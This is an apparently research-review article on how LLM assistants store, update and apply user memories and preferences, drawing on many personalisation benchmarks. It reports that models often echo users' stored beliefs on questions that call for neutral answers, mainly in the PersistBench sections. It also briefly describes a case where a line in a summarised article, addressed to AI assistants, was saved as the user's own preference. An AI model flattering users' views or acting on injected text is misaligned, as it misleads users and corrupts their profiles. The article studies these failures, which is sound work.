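Facts about a user's circumstances can be easier to update than tastes, because some events rule out the old entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A new statement may concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland. Or it may concern a different attribute that affects the old one, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

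Their benchmark has 400 such conflicts and tests each in three ways. For the cyclist, the first test is a question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes they do, and the third is a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests. Models often accepted the false assumption in the second kind of test.

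Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot. The answer treated as correct is that they have moved away, but they could be on holiday. The broken leg conflicts more clearly with the entry about cycling, but the leg will heal, so the assistant should suspend the entry instead of deleting it.

### Conflicts without dates

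If a profile contains only "Vegetarian" and "Ordered a ribeye steak", an assistant can't tell which came first. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) divides preferences into established, uncertain and revised ones. The diet here is uncertain, because the steak order conflicts with it and there are no dates to show that it was revised. The paper's strategies for such situations include checking with the user and hedging, which means offering options without committing to one reading. An assistant could hedge here by recommending a restaurant with good meat and vegetarian dishes, which would inconvenience the user very little. Hedging is harder when the entries are "Lives in Bristol" and "Lives in Manchester", because no restaurant is convenient for both.

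Both entries may also be true. *Cupid* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 756 interaction histories built around preferences that depend on context. A user might avoid meat at home but eat it when entertaining clients, and the steakhouse would then suit Thursday but not the weekend. A rule that always keeps the newer entry would lose this distinction. *Weaver* (Shi, 2026) describes a system that treats two preferences as conflicting only if they apply to the same time and situation, and reports that the system outperformed leading alternatives on PersonaMem.

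### What to keep with each entry

A system can prevent many of these problems by storing the date, the source and the user's original wording with each entry. As in the client-dinner profile, dates and sources can resolve conflicts that the entries alone cannot. The original wording preserves qualifications such as "when I'm with clients", which a short attribute tends to omit.

HorizonBench provides the evidence for keeping the original wording. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon write notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preferences, and then answer from the notes alone. Gemini's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 42.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.0% to 21.5%, so even strong models told to record changes left out useful information.

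The source of a profile entry matters because assistants can wrongly attribute other people's words to the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarised a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Both models saved that line as the user's own preference every time.

There is less direct evidence for storing dates. Dates alone aren't enough for a model to detect an implied change, since the models in HorizonBench read the conversations in order and still missed many. None of these experiments added a date or a source to otherwise identical entries, so we don't know how much either improves answers. The main reason to store them is that a system can't reconstruct them later.

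The evidence for marking old entries as old is better. When Guo and colleagues replaced the ambiguous "still thinking about" remark with a statement that the value was no longer current, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 98.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.3% to 62.5%. Replacing the remark with neutral text gave 95.0% and 62.3%, so mentioning the old value did not lower accuracy when it was clearly labelled as out of date.

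*PACMI* (2026) applies this idea to a whole memory store. The system records where entries came from and marks outdated ones as invalid without erasing them. It was significantly more accurate than the strongest alternative on the paper's own benchmark. When a language model rewrote old entries instead, performance collapsed on questions about the past, such as where the user used to live.

The system should also work out the current state when it stores new information, instead of leaving this to the model that writes the answer. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, and it correctly named the item in a given slot in only 9 of 40 cases. When it was given the final state, it was right in all 40. Real user histories don't look like these logs, but a long chain of dependent changes is easier to resolve one step at a time. Chao and colleagues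 take this approach in a prototype, CUPMem. Before saving a new statement, it looks for older entries that the statement affects.

One such link connects "Vegetarian" with "Does not eat meat", which came from a summary of the same chat. If the user starts eating meat again, both entries must be removed. *PACMI* includes a mechanism that passes changes along these links. The mechanism updated the dependent entries correctly, but it had no statistically significant effect on final answers in the small stores tested.

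## What irrelevant profile facts do to answers

A profile can make an answer worse even when every entry is true and up to date. Models keep many irrelevant attributes even when asked to filter them out, so these will often reach the prompt. Some effects are harmless. A reply about the client dinner might also wish the user luck with the marathon, which only makes it a few words longer. But if the assistant passes over a good restaurant for a health-food café because of the marathon, the recommendation is worse and the user may never learn why. Tests of over-personalisation often count both as failures.

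### Personal details where they don't belong

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, with and without memory, on 1,700 questions about 20 users. The users' profiles come from a collection of long, multi-session conversations. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. In another, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. The second question is bait because it relates to the user's interests but concerns someone else.

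The models used either a plain embedding search of old conversations or one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemU and MemOS) that also organise what they store. The scores in the table are averages over the six models, and 100 means no over-personalisation.

| Type of question | No memory | Plain search | Three memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user's interests | 100 | 67 | 31 |
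| Bait | 98 | 49 | 29 |
| Similar questions that call for varied answers | 66 | 50 | 51 |
| Contains a false claim about a subject close to the user | 89 | 54 | 52 |
| Invites agreement with an extreme value judgement | 89 | 59 | 57 |
| Refers to something the user never said | 39 | 22 | 19 |

Hu and colleagues used an LLM judge to score every type except the third, for which they measured how much the answers differed in meaning. With memory, the models' answers to different questions were more similar.

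The scores show how badly memory can affect answers, but not how often, because Hu and colleagues kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate when annotators compared it with the answer without memory. A model without memory is expected to score 100 on unrelated questions, since it has no information about the user's hobbies to mention.

The prompt also encouraged personal touches, with instructions to act as the user's friend and work in memories when relevant. In one published example, about budgeting, the text from the memory system added instructions not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain briefly how the answer avoided this. A model that follows these instructions has to mention preferences that have nothing to do with budgeting.

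### How distractors get in and gain influence

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems rarely returned nothing. Even for wholly unrelated questions, they returned many entries, most with little similarity to the question. A minimum similarity threshold would exclude many of these, but it would not help with bait questions, because the entries MemU retrieved for them had an average similarity of about 80%.

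Once in the prompt, the entries drew more than twice as much of the model's attention as the question did, after correction for length, which Hu and colleagues call "memory hijacking". However, their detailed attention analysis covers only Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a correlation between attention and bad answers does not show that one causes the other. Hu and colleagues did not test whether altering the attention reduces the errors, as Guo and colleagues found it did in the experiment on outdated values.

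### Decoration, advice and unrequested care

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual questions with a profile of ten attributes, including age, profession, health and mood. They say the answers showed four patterns of irrelevant personalisation but describe only three.

The mildest effect is a decorative mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between GDP and GNP, then told a retired police officer that GDP measures an economy much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. Another effect is inflated advice, where the user's circumstances become the focus of the answer. When a user asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered condolences for a grandparent's death and explained why liquidity mattered for the user's inheritance. A third effect is unrequested care.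 Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a balance sheet to a student, then brought up her new baby, money worries and lost sleep, and suggested that she contact her college's counselling service.

The explanation itself was correct in all three cases. The police comparison only adds a needless sentence, but an unprompted reference to grief or anxiety could upset someone or embarrass them in front of a colleague. Some users may like the extra attention, though. Annotators rated answers to such questions slightly more useful with a profile than without one (3.4 against 3.1 out of 5).

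An LLM judge scored the answers, with 100 meaning no irrelevant personalisation. Adding a profile lowered the average score from 99.9 to 50.9, and models ranged from 97.3 (GPT-5.4 mini) to 10.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Adding retrieved conversations instead lowered the average only to 95.4, probably because the system first checked whether the question needed any memory, which a question about GDP, for example, does not. The systems in OP-Bench did not have this step.

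The scores of individual models are unreliable. With both a profile and memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 in the main experiment but 20.0 in a later test that apparently used the same settings. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 51.0 between the same two tests.

### Right answers that turn wrong

A profile can also change the facts in an answer. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, used about 7,200 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Models answered the questions with no user preference, then with a relevant preference about style, such as wanting background information. Some models also answered with five irrelevant preferences, on topics such as vegan skincare and online courses, or with all six preferences together.

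The breakage rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. If Q* is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without preferences, then

breakage rate = 1 − (share of Q* still answered correctly with preferences)

| Model | One relevant preference | Five irrelevant | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8% | 13.3% | – |
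| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Janus 7B | 21.9% | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 20.6% | 21.1% |

For the other models, the researchers published rates only for relevant preferences. The rates were 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, 7.6% for Gemma 2 27B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 16.7% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 32B had 10.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 19.6% without it, and Qwen3 8B had 18.4% with it and 16.4% without it.

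Irrelevant preferences harmed answers about as much as relevant ones, except in Janus, where they did twice as much harm. Janus is a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on following varied preferences, which may have made it worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

Some of the errors are easy to trace to the user's preference. One model correctly answered that spirit possession isn't real. But when the user preferred answers with context and background, it discussed the beliefs of various cultures and then chose "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits."

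Breakage overstates the loss of accuracy because it ignores wrong answers that become right. Okite and colleagues also published a measure of total change, which lets us calculate these gains. For every 100 questions that Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly without a preference, 5.6 became wrong when a relevant preference was added, and about 4.7 that it had answered wrongly became right. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.8 became wrong and about 16 became right. Most of the breakage in these two models is therefore instability, which almost any extra text might cause. Mistral 7B lost more accuracy, with 26 answers becoming wrong and about 13 becoming right.

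Wang and colleagues tested three newer models on school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and found that adding a profile reduced overall accuracy by up to 4.3%. This loss is small on average, but users cannot tell which answers it affects.

### Advice with options missing

Many requests have no single right answer, so a profile can distort the advice without making any statement false. Wang and colleagues asked models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people. For each question, they pooled the options the models suggested and marked which would be useful to each person. The models' answers included an average of 81.3% of the useful options without personal information, 43.5% with a profile, and 39.6% with a profile and retrieved conversations.

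Annotators rated the personalised answers almost as useful as the others (4.3–4.5 against 4.6 out of 5), and a shorter list can be better. But people who see only one list can't tell which options it leaves out. When asked about common sources of extra income, models steered people aged 22 or younger towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and mentioned consulting less often to people in poor health. They also steered women towards crafts and photography, although the women had not asked for suggestions based on their gender. This analysis covers one question and compares 42 options across several attributes, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

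### Leaks between areas of life, and agreement

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with short profiles of 4–16 memories, all included in the prompt. In 200 cases, memories from one area of life could leak into an answer about another, for example from education into health. Another 200 tested whether a model favoured the user's stored beliefs when the question called for a neutral or factual answer. In the last 100, the model needed a memory to answer well. The table shows failure rates for seven of the models.

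| Model | Leakage | Agreement with stored beliefs | Relevant memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

The median failure rates across all 18 models were 53% for leakage, 97.8% for agreement and 16.5% for using relevant memories. GPT-4o and Llama leaked little but often failed to use relevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as little as Llama and used relevant memories almost every time, so a model can keep leakage low without neglecting relevant memories.

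Ordinary use should produce far fewer failures than Pulipaka and colleagues found, because they searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also asked each leakage and agreement question three times and recorded a failure if any of the three answers was bad. A rate of 53% could therefore mean a rate as low as 22% for a single answer. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. This suggests that most leakage comes from memories that seem related to the request because they share a phrase or broad theme with it, for example. In another common failure, the model applied the user's own attributes to other people in the question.

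The agreement failures are more worrying because they change what the answer asserts. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they asked for assessments of philosophers. Asked to assess a philosopher who defends reductionism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a student who favoured holism that a parent's addiction was a real-life example of why holistic thinking matters. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the responses reversed direction too. A user who asks for an assessment and gets their own opinion back may take it for independent support.

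### Reducing the damage without losing useful memories

The most direct remedy is to keep distractors out of the prompt, but filtering by similarity also removes useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict similarity threshold cut leakage from 50% to 0% but raised failures to use relevant memories from 20% to 97%. A language model worked better as a filter, cutting leakage from 50% to 31% while raising those failures only from 19% to 27%. The language model filter hardly affected agreement with the user's belief, probably because that belief is usually on the same subject as the question.

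Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory and changed only the layout. A language model sorted the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, and the assistant received the grouped memories instead of a plain list. In one version, the sorting model could add its own headings. The table shows average failure rates for seven models on PersistBench.

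| What the assistant received | Leakage | Relevant memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Fixed headings plus any the model added | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories above a similarity threshold | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Plain list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| The same instruction, with fixed and added headings | 25.4% | 30.7% |

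Flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models. They did no visible harm when memories were relevant, and the improvement there, under three cases in 100, could be chance. The instruction to ignore memories reduced leakage much more, but it led to about eight extra failures per 100 cases where memory should have helped. Neither layout reduced agreement much, and it stayed at around 95%.

Sorting memories under headings works best when each memory and request belongs to one area of life. The client dinner involves several, because it depends on the user's diet, work, budget and location. Sorting can also separate a memory from the one that explains it. Hannoon and colleagues rejected another dataset for this reason. It contains the entry "She began weekly therapy sessions", which refers to the user's girlfriend and makes sense only after earlier entries about her.

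Okite and colleagues instead had the model answer without seeing any preferences, then edit the answer to fit the relevant ones. This cut the breakage rate of Llama 3.3 70B to about 1%, whether the preferences were relevant, irrelevant or mixed. For Mistral 7B, breakage with a relevant preference rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, so the method needs a model that can edit without introducing errors. It also suits only questions whose answer is the same for everyone. For example, if the model picks a restaurant without knowing the user's city, editing the description can't fix the choice.

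Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant mentions rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options in its advice rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 21.5 to 81.0 and its share of useful options from 22.1% to 36.3%, about half its share with no profile. Most of the narrowing of the advice therefore remained even though most of the irrelevant mentions were gone. Without those mentions, users also lose the clearest sign that their profile has shaped the advice.

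## Why models use preferences they can recognise as irrelevant

Jang and colleagues found evidence that a model can recognise a preference as irrelevant and still use it in an answer. When they asked Gemma 4 31B only to label preferences, it correctly marked 99% of the unsuitable ones "Suppress". When they asked it to write answers instead, it received a leakage rating of 9.44 out of 10 for those same preferences.

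The preferences came from the benchmark in *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Each of its ten invented users has about 152 stored entries, including five preferences about how the assistant should write. These cover its role, format, tone, use of emojis or bold text, and a nickname for the user. The model writes messages on the user's behalf to formal recipients such as a court clerk or a tax officer. Three annotators labelled whether each preference suited each message, and the researchers kept only the unanimous cases, so most people would find these judgments easy. The models' failures were often absurd. One model explained a user's rental history in the voice of a comedian, and another introduced a user to an insurance agent as "Rambo".

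All ten models that Yoon and colleagues tested could list the stored preferences perfectly, so the models had not overlooked them. Jang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising unsuitable preferences and ignoring them in all four open models they tested: Gemma, Qwen3.5 27B, Ministral 3 8B and Ministral 3 14B. On BenchPreS, these models correctly labelled 79–99% of the unsuitable preferences as ones to suppress, but their answers had leakage ratings above 9.

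### Where the decision goes wrong

The failure could occur when the model assesses whether a preference fits, when it decides whether to use that preference, or when it writes an answer that contradicts a correct decision.

Jang and colleagues tested the first possibility by probing the models' internal states, as Guo and colleagues did for outdated values. They trained a probe on a model's states while it labelled preferences, then tested the probe on the same model's states as it prepared to write an answer. In the middle and late layers, the probe distinguished suitable from unsuitable preferences with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 or higher, compared with about 0.5 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The information was therefore still present when the model began its answer, although high probe confidence did not reliably predict correct behaviour.

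The researchers asked each model to write its labels and then its answer in a single reply, so that they could distinguish wrong decisions from badly executed ones. They tested four models on three sets of preferences. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model more often followed a wrong label than ignored a correct one.

The labels were also worse than when labelling was the only task. In the most extreme case, the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed fell from 84% to 19%, while the share of suitable ones it correctly used rose from 87% to 100%.

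### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes two possible causes of such a change. Suppose the model scores how well each preference fits and applies those above a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate suitable from unsuitable preferences. Bias is a tendency towards either applying or rejecting preferences, which depends on where the threshold lies. A model can therefore apply too many preferences because it has lost the ability to tell suitable ones from unsuitable ones, or because its threshold is too low.

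Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the threshold, or criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of suitable preferences that the model applies, and F is the share of unsuitable ones that it applies. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If a model applies 84% of the suitable preferences and 16% of the unsuitable ones, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. If the shares rise to 98% and 50%, the z values become about 2 and 0. The model now applies half of the unsuitable preferences, but d′ is still 2 and only the threshold, c, has changed, from 0 to −1.

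Models don't have a general bias towards acting. Dong and colleagues asked open models whether using a tool was wise in various physical situations. Of the 21 models whose threshold for saying yes they could determine well, 18 were too reluctant to say it. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. Manipulating the bias reliably changed the threshold in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to change, but reliably changed sensitivity in only three of them.

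### Asking for an answer shifts the score

Jang and colleagues measured the score directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels just before it writes one:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score means Apply is more likely. The researchers compared three prompts, which asked for labels alone, labels followed by the fixed phrase "Task completed.", and labels followed by a personalised answer. They measured the score before the model wrote any of the answer, so any difference had to come from the request for an answer.

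Asking for an answer raised the average score in all 12 combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. Asking for the fixed phrase had almost no effect on three models but moved Gemma's scores towards Suppress.

For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, the average shift was 2.44, though the shift for any one preference may be larger or smaller. The probability of Apply is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the score. If a playful tone in a letter to a court clerk scores −1.0 when the model only has to label the preference, the probability is 27% and the model chooses Suppress. When the prompt also requests the letter, the average shift would raise the score to 1.44 and the probability to 81%, so the model would choose Apply. The same shift would raise a score of −4.0 to −1.56 and the probability from 2% to 17%, so the model would still suppress that preference.

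To check whether sensitivity had also changed, the researchers calculated how often a suitable preference scored higher than an unsuitable one. Adding the same amount to every score would not change this figure. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the change was within the margin they had set for noise. However, some of these margins were wide, and sensitivity fell in nine of the 12, so the request for an answer may also reduce sensitivity a little.

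Two further checks support the explanation. The shift remained when the researchers filled in all the earlier labels correctly, so it did not depend on an early wrong label influencing the later ones. They also replaced the fixed phrase with an arithmetic problem for Ministral 3 14B, to test whether any additional task would have the same effect. The arithmetic raised the score by an average of 0.47, compared with 1.51 for the personalised answer, so the extra work might explain up to a third of the shift in this model.

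### How much the bias explains

The bias can't explain all the leakage. When Gemma wrote labels and an answer in the same reply, it still correctly suppressed 90% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences, and its leakage rating was 1.83, compared with 9.44 without the labels. Gemma had to answer in both cases, so the request for an answer can't by itself explain the difference. More likely, a model that writes an answer straight away never considers each preference separately.

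The instructions in the prompt also affect which preferences a model uses. The standard BenchPreS prompt includes the instruction that stored information "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Yoon and colleagues added two sentences telling the model to include only preferences that suited the task and to suppress any that violated its norms. The table shows the effect, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

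| Model | Unsuitable applied | Suitable applied | d′ | Unsuitable applied, with instruction | Suitable applied, with instruction | d′, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 0.11 | 12.8% | 84.9% | 2.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 0.87 | 40.7% | 84.8% | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 1.10 | 14.0% | 84.8% | 2.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 1.37 | 21.5% | 86.6% | 1.89 |

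With the instruction, d′ rose in all four models. If the instruction had only raised the threshold, d′ would have stayed the same and the models would have lost many more suitable preferences. Gemini barely distinguished suitable from unsuitable preferences in its messages without the instruction, but did so better than any other model with it. The instruction seems to have made the models use knowledge they had not been using. These d′ values are rough because the calculation assumes normally distributed scores and combines five very different kinds of preference.

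Yoon and colleagues argue that models adjust personalisation as a whole, because those that apply more suitable preferences also tend to apply more unsuitable ones. This pattern fits their weaker models better than the four in the table. Without the instruction, these four applied almost the same share of suitable preferences, but between 41% and 86% of unsuitable ones.

More reasoning did not by itself reduce models' use of irrelevant preferences. Jang and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, and its leakage rating on BenchPreS stayed between 8.0 and 8.2. Yoon and colleagues found that two other models applied more preferences, both relevant and irrelevant, when reasoning was switched on. In one example, the model treated a school-newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as requirements in its reasoning and checked that it had met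 each one.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. With the instruction to be selective, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version on both suitable and unsuitable preferences. When Jang and colleagues told Gemma to label each preference during its reasoning, its leakage rating fell from 9.57 to 5.08.

### Correcting the bias or deciding separately

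If the bias causes wrong decisions, removing it should reduce them. Jang and colleagues estimated the average shift for each model and dataset from a fifth of the examples, then subtracted it from every score before the model chose a label. With this correction, Ministral 3 8B suppressed 71% of the unsuitable preferences on BenchPreS, up from 15%.

The correction also made models miss some suitable preferences. On a set of everyday requests, the share of suitable preferences that Ministral 3 14B correctly applied fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The answers on this set improved less than the labels did. Leakage fell by only 0.3–0.4 points in three models and not at all in Gemma, whose measured bias on this set was small. The method also needs labelled examples and access to the model's probabilities.

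A simpler remedy is to split the task into two calls. In the first, the model only labels the preferences. In the second, it receives these labels and produces the answer. The table compares this with the other two arrangements. The ratings for leakage and fulfilment (use of the suitable preferences) are averages over the four models.

| Preferences | Measure | Answer only | Labels and answer in one reply | Labels in a separate call |
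|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | Leakage | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| BenchPreS | Fulfilment | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Everyday, stated | Leakage | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Everyday, stated | Fulfilment | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Everyday, implied by past chats | Leakage | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Everyday, implied by past chats | Fulfilment | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The separate call worked very well on BenchPreS, where it reduced leakage and improved fulfilment. For stated everyday preferences, most of the benefit came from labelling itself rather than from the separate call. For implied preferences, the separate call was on average no better than labelling in the same reply. It reduced leakage in Qwen and Gemma but increased it in both Ministral models. A separate call keeps the pending answer from influencing the decision, but it doesn't help the model work out what an old conversation implies about the user.

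### Inferring what the request intends

The everyday requests come from RPEval, which Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* Its three labels are Ignore, for a preference that should not affect the answer; Support, for one that is useful but optional; and Dominate, for one that the answer must follow. Jang and colleagues combined Support and Dominate into Apply.

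In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The preference and the request are both about sound, so similarity search would retrieve the preference, but fast tracks would keep the user awake. Feng, Gan and colleagues designed a method called RP-Reasoner, which treats the wording of the request as a clue to whether the user wants the preference applied. It uses Bayes' rule, where i is a possible intention, q is the request and m is the stored information:

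P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The first factor is the probability that a user with this intention would have phrased the request this way. To estimate it, the language model predicts how the user would ideally have expressed each intention and compares that with the actual request. Someone who wanted strongly rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, which counts against that intention. The second factor is how plausible the intention is given the information the assistant has about the user. The method ranks the intentions on each factor, adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the lowest total. Ranking is simpler than estimating probabilities, but a very strong clue in the wording may count no more than a slight one.

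On RPEval requests with several stored preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24.0% of answers, compared with 1.3% for a plain prompt and 6.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Feng, Gan and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the bad cases they collected from a large commercial assistant. It handled 83.4% of the individual preferences in these cases correctly and got every preference right in 73.4% of answers. A plain prompt already achieved 54.8% and 48.2% on the same cases, so RP-Reasoner added 25–29 percentage points. Because the test contained only past failures, it can't show whether the method would make previously good answers worse.

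Results on the commercial cases got much worse when the prompt included a reminder to judge whether each memory was relevant. With the reminder, only 12.6% of answers handled every preference correctly. A similar instruction helped on BenchPreS, so developers can't assume that a prompt that works for tone and nicknames will work for everyday recommendations.

### How well models recognise irrelevance

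RPEval also casts doubt on whether models usually recognise an irrelevant preference. When Feng, Gan and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant preference and asked only for a label, GPT-5 chose Ignore in 12% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 28% and DeepSeek-V3 in 38%, compared with 86% for people. Jang and colleagues' four models correctly suppressed 74–81% of the irrelevant preferences in the stated RPEval set.

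Several differences could explain this. Jang and colleagues used newer models, translated the requests from Chinese into English and offered two labels instead of three. With three labels, a cautious model can choose Support as a compromise, which counts as an error if the right label is Ignore. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. The models Zhang and colleagues tested also kept too many attributes when their only task was to select them, so recognition is probably less reliable for ordinary requests than BenchPreS suggests.

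Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their evidence is weak because the smallest of the four models they tested, Qwen2.5 7B, had the lowest score, 6%.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same. For example, a user who likes extremely spicy food asks what to order, either when eating alone or when sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The preference is equally true in both situations, but it should guide the answer only when the user is eating alone.

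Each model first chose from four written replies, then wrote its own. The table shows the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
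| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Even in pairs where a model had chosen suitable replies for both situations, it used the preference in both answers it wrote itself 72–92% of the time. This resembles the gap that Jang and colleagues found, but bias may not be the only cause. The four replies include an answer without the preference, whereas a model writing freely has to think of one. Lu and colleagues propose having the model draft one answer with the preference and one without, then choose between them, but have not tested this.

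One test used a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra wrote suitable answers for both situations in 26.8% of cases, up from 17.9%. But two of the five models that completed the test became slightly more likely to use the preference in both answers.

The wording of the decision also matters. In a separate test without written answers, a classifier judged the preference relevant to both the suitable and the unsuitable situation in 98.6% of pairs. When it also had to say whether the preference should be applied, it said yes in 88% of the suitable situations and 25% of the unsuitable ones. An assistant that checks only whether a preference is relevant would therefore miss nearly all of the unsuitable situations.

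The low success rates for written answers probably overstate the problem. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and walking to another café later. PairPref counts this as a failure, but the advice is sensible given the user's preference. In a sample of 200 pairs, some of them revised beforehand, both human annotators agreed with the original labels for 90%. An LLM judge scored the written answers, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings.

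### Preferences that models remember but ignore

Models can also make the opposite mistake and neglect a preference that should affect the answer. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 preferences and facts about 50 invented users. In a typical case, the system first answers a direct question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In a separate session, it suggests a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A system that recommends a meadow fails the second test, even if it correctly reports the pollen allergy in the first.

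Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full chat history was the best of the 16 systems, but it acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3%, or 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. The systems were least likely to act on health information. Emotional and therapy-related information came next, even though the systems remembered it best.

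These rates may overstate how often models neglected preferences. An answer passed the second test only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without memory. If the model would have suggested a low-pollen location even without memory, its answer could fail despite suiting the user.

The researchers then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had remembered a preference but not acted on it. In 31% of them, the model gave a suitable answer once it was given the original conversation, so the system had failed to retrieve the right material for the second request. In another 53%, the model gave a suitable answer only when the prompt stated the preference outright, so it had failed to infer it from the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model did not give a suitable answer even then.

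Most of this neglect therefore came from failing to find the preference, rather than failing to apply it. The direct question mentioned allergies, which helped the system find the allergy, but the picnic request didn't mention them. However, stating a preference right beside the request may also make the model more likely to use it, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger bias towards using preferences rather than better understanding.

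### Whether one account fits both failures

A lower threshold produces more overuse and less neglect, so a single fixed threshold can't explain why the same assistant overuses some preferences and neglects others. The account works better if the bias depends on how plainly the preference appears in the prompt. A preference in a short list beside the request would then have a strong advantage, while one implied by an old conversation would have little or none. This would also fit OP-Bench's finding that models attend more to retrieved entries than to the question.

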